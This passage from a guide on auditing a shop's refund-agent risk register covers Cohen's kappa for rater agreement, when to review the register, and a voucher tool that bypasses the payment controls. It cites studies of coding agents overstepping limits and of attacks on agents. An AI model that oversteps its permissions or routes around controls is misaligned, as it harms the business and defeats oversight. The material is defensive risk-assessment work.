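The wrongful refusal, where a customer is owed a refund and doesn't get it, is the most interesting of these. Every row so far about a wrong refund decision concerns money the shop shouldn't have paid, probably because the table began as a list of ways to lose money.

### Cohen's kappa

The two people agreed on 14 of the 20 incidents, or 70%. Some of that would happen even if they chose at random, especially when a lot of incidents belong under one heading. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, gives the standard formula:

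κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the shop's test:

1. Observed agreement is (6 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.70.
2. For chance agreement, multiply the two people's totals for each heading, add the results and divide by 20 × 20. That gives (7×8 + 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×3 + 3×3) ÷ 400 = 97 ÷ 400 = 0.2425.
3. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.2425) ÷ (1 − 0.2425) = 0.60.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, 0.60 is on the border between "moderate" and "substantial". Researchers don't always agree much more closely. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, two coders reached 0.75 when sorting attacks into main classes, but only 0.37 when judging where a safeguard takes effect. One also found 280 attacks in the literature and the other 251, with only 164 in common. The shop's test avoids that problem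 by giving both people the same 20 incidents, so it can't show whether they would have recognised the same incidents in a log.

With 20 incidents, kappa is imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.87. If the head of payments had filed the disclosed refund limit under "customer data disclosed", as the tester did, kappa would have risen to 0.67. *Beyond Training* (2026) had only seven items to rate, and a single changed rating moved kappa by about 0.13. It therefore reports raw agreement next to kappa, and the shop should do the same. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of risks with incident data and found κ = 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because that interval includes zero, the result is compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

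Kappa is also misleading when nearly all the incidents are alike. Suppose both people put 19 of 20 incidents under "wrongful payment" and one under "no row", but they pick different ones for "no row". They agree on 18 incidents, or 90%. Chance agreement is (19×19 + 1×1) ÷ 400 = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. *Agents of Chaos* reports a field with 98.98% agreement and a kappa of about zero. Picking varied incidents avoids this problem.

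A language model, rather than a person, could reasonably sort a long log once the shop has checked its judgements against those of two people on each heading. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* compared models' judgements with human ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.85 on whether an agent had read files it shouldn't, but 0.37 on whether the agent had followed instructions. The model scored about zero on two rare kinds of violation, mainly because of the same quirk in the formula.

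After the repairs, the two people should repeat the test with 20 new incidents, because they will remember the old ones. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports high agreement after a similar process. Two raters used a draft rulebook to label about a fifth of 156 incidents, settled their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then labelled the incidents, and a second labelling of 31 matched the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. They chose from only four broad causes, which is easier than choosing from dozens of rows in a register.

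A high kappa doesn't mean the table is complete. Two people can agree perfectly that an incident fits no row, and a table with one row called "Agent causes harm" would never produce a disagreement. Even if all 20 incidents fit and were a random sample, as many as 14% of all incidents could still have no row, at the 95% confidence level. The sample also excludes incidents that nobody has reported.

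### When to review the table again

A table that passes the test in December can have gaps by January if the agent changes. These changes should each lead to a review:

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| New model, new version or different safeguards | Likelihood estimates, after rerunning the test refunds |
| New tool, or a new function in an old one | Whether the agent can now do something that has no row |
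| Wider permission or a higher limit | Impact ratings in every row that involves the permission |
| New kind of input, such as customers' photos | Attack vectors |
| Change to what the agent remembers, or who can write to it | Memory rows |
| Second agent, or a new connection between agents | Links between rows, and which agent trusts which |
| Supplier changes a version, a tool description or the meaning of a result | Rows with that component's code |
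| Control fails a test, or someone removes it | Every row that relies on it |
| Change to the returns policy | What counts as a wrongful refund or refusal |
| Incident that fits no row | The missing row, then the 20-incident test |
| New edition of a published list | New or changed categories only |

Most of these reviews should be small. If the shop changes the tracking supplier, it needs to review only the rows with code C4. Some products are updated too often for a full review after every release. The busiest project in OWASP's survey, trycua/cua, averaged a new release every eight hours. For frequent updates, automatic tests can run each time, and a person needs to open the register only if a test fails or the update changes what the agent can do. The shop can also start a review when its existing check finds a changed tool description.

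The triggers work only if somebody notices the change. Developers usually know about a new tool first, so the shop could make updating the register part of the tool's release approval. A full review every six months would catch changes that everybody missed, such as a permission that someone widened for a weekend sale and never narrowed.

Suppose the developers give the refund agent a tool for sending $50 vouchers to unhappy customers. The new tool triggers a review, and the head of payments asks which controls apply to it. The price check, the $200 limit and the record of refused claims are all in the payment program, which vouchers don't go through. After the shop correctly blocks a refund, the customer could ask for vouchers instead, as many times as they like.
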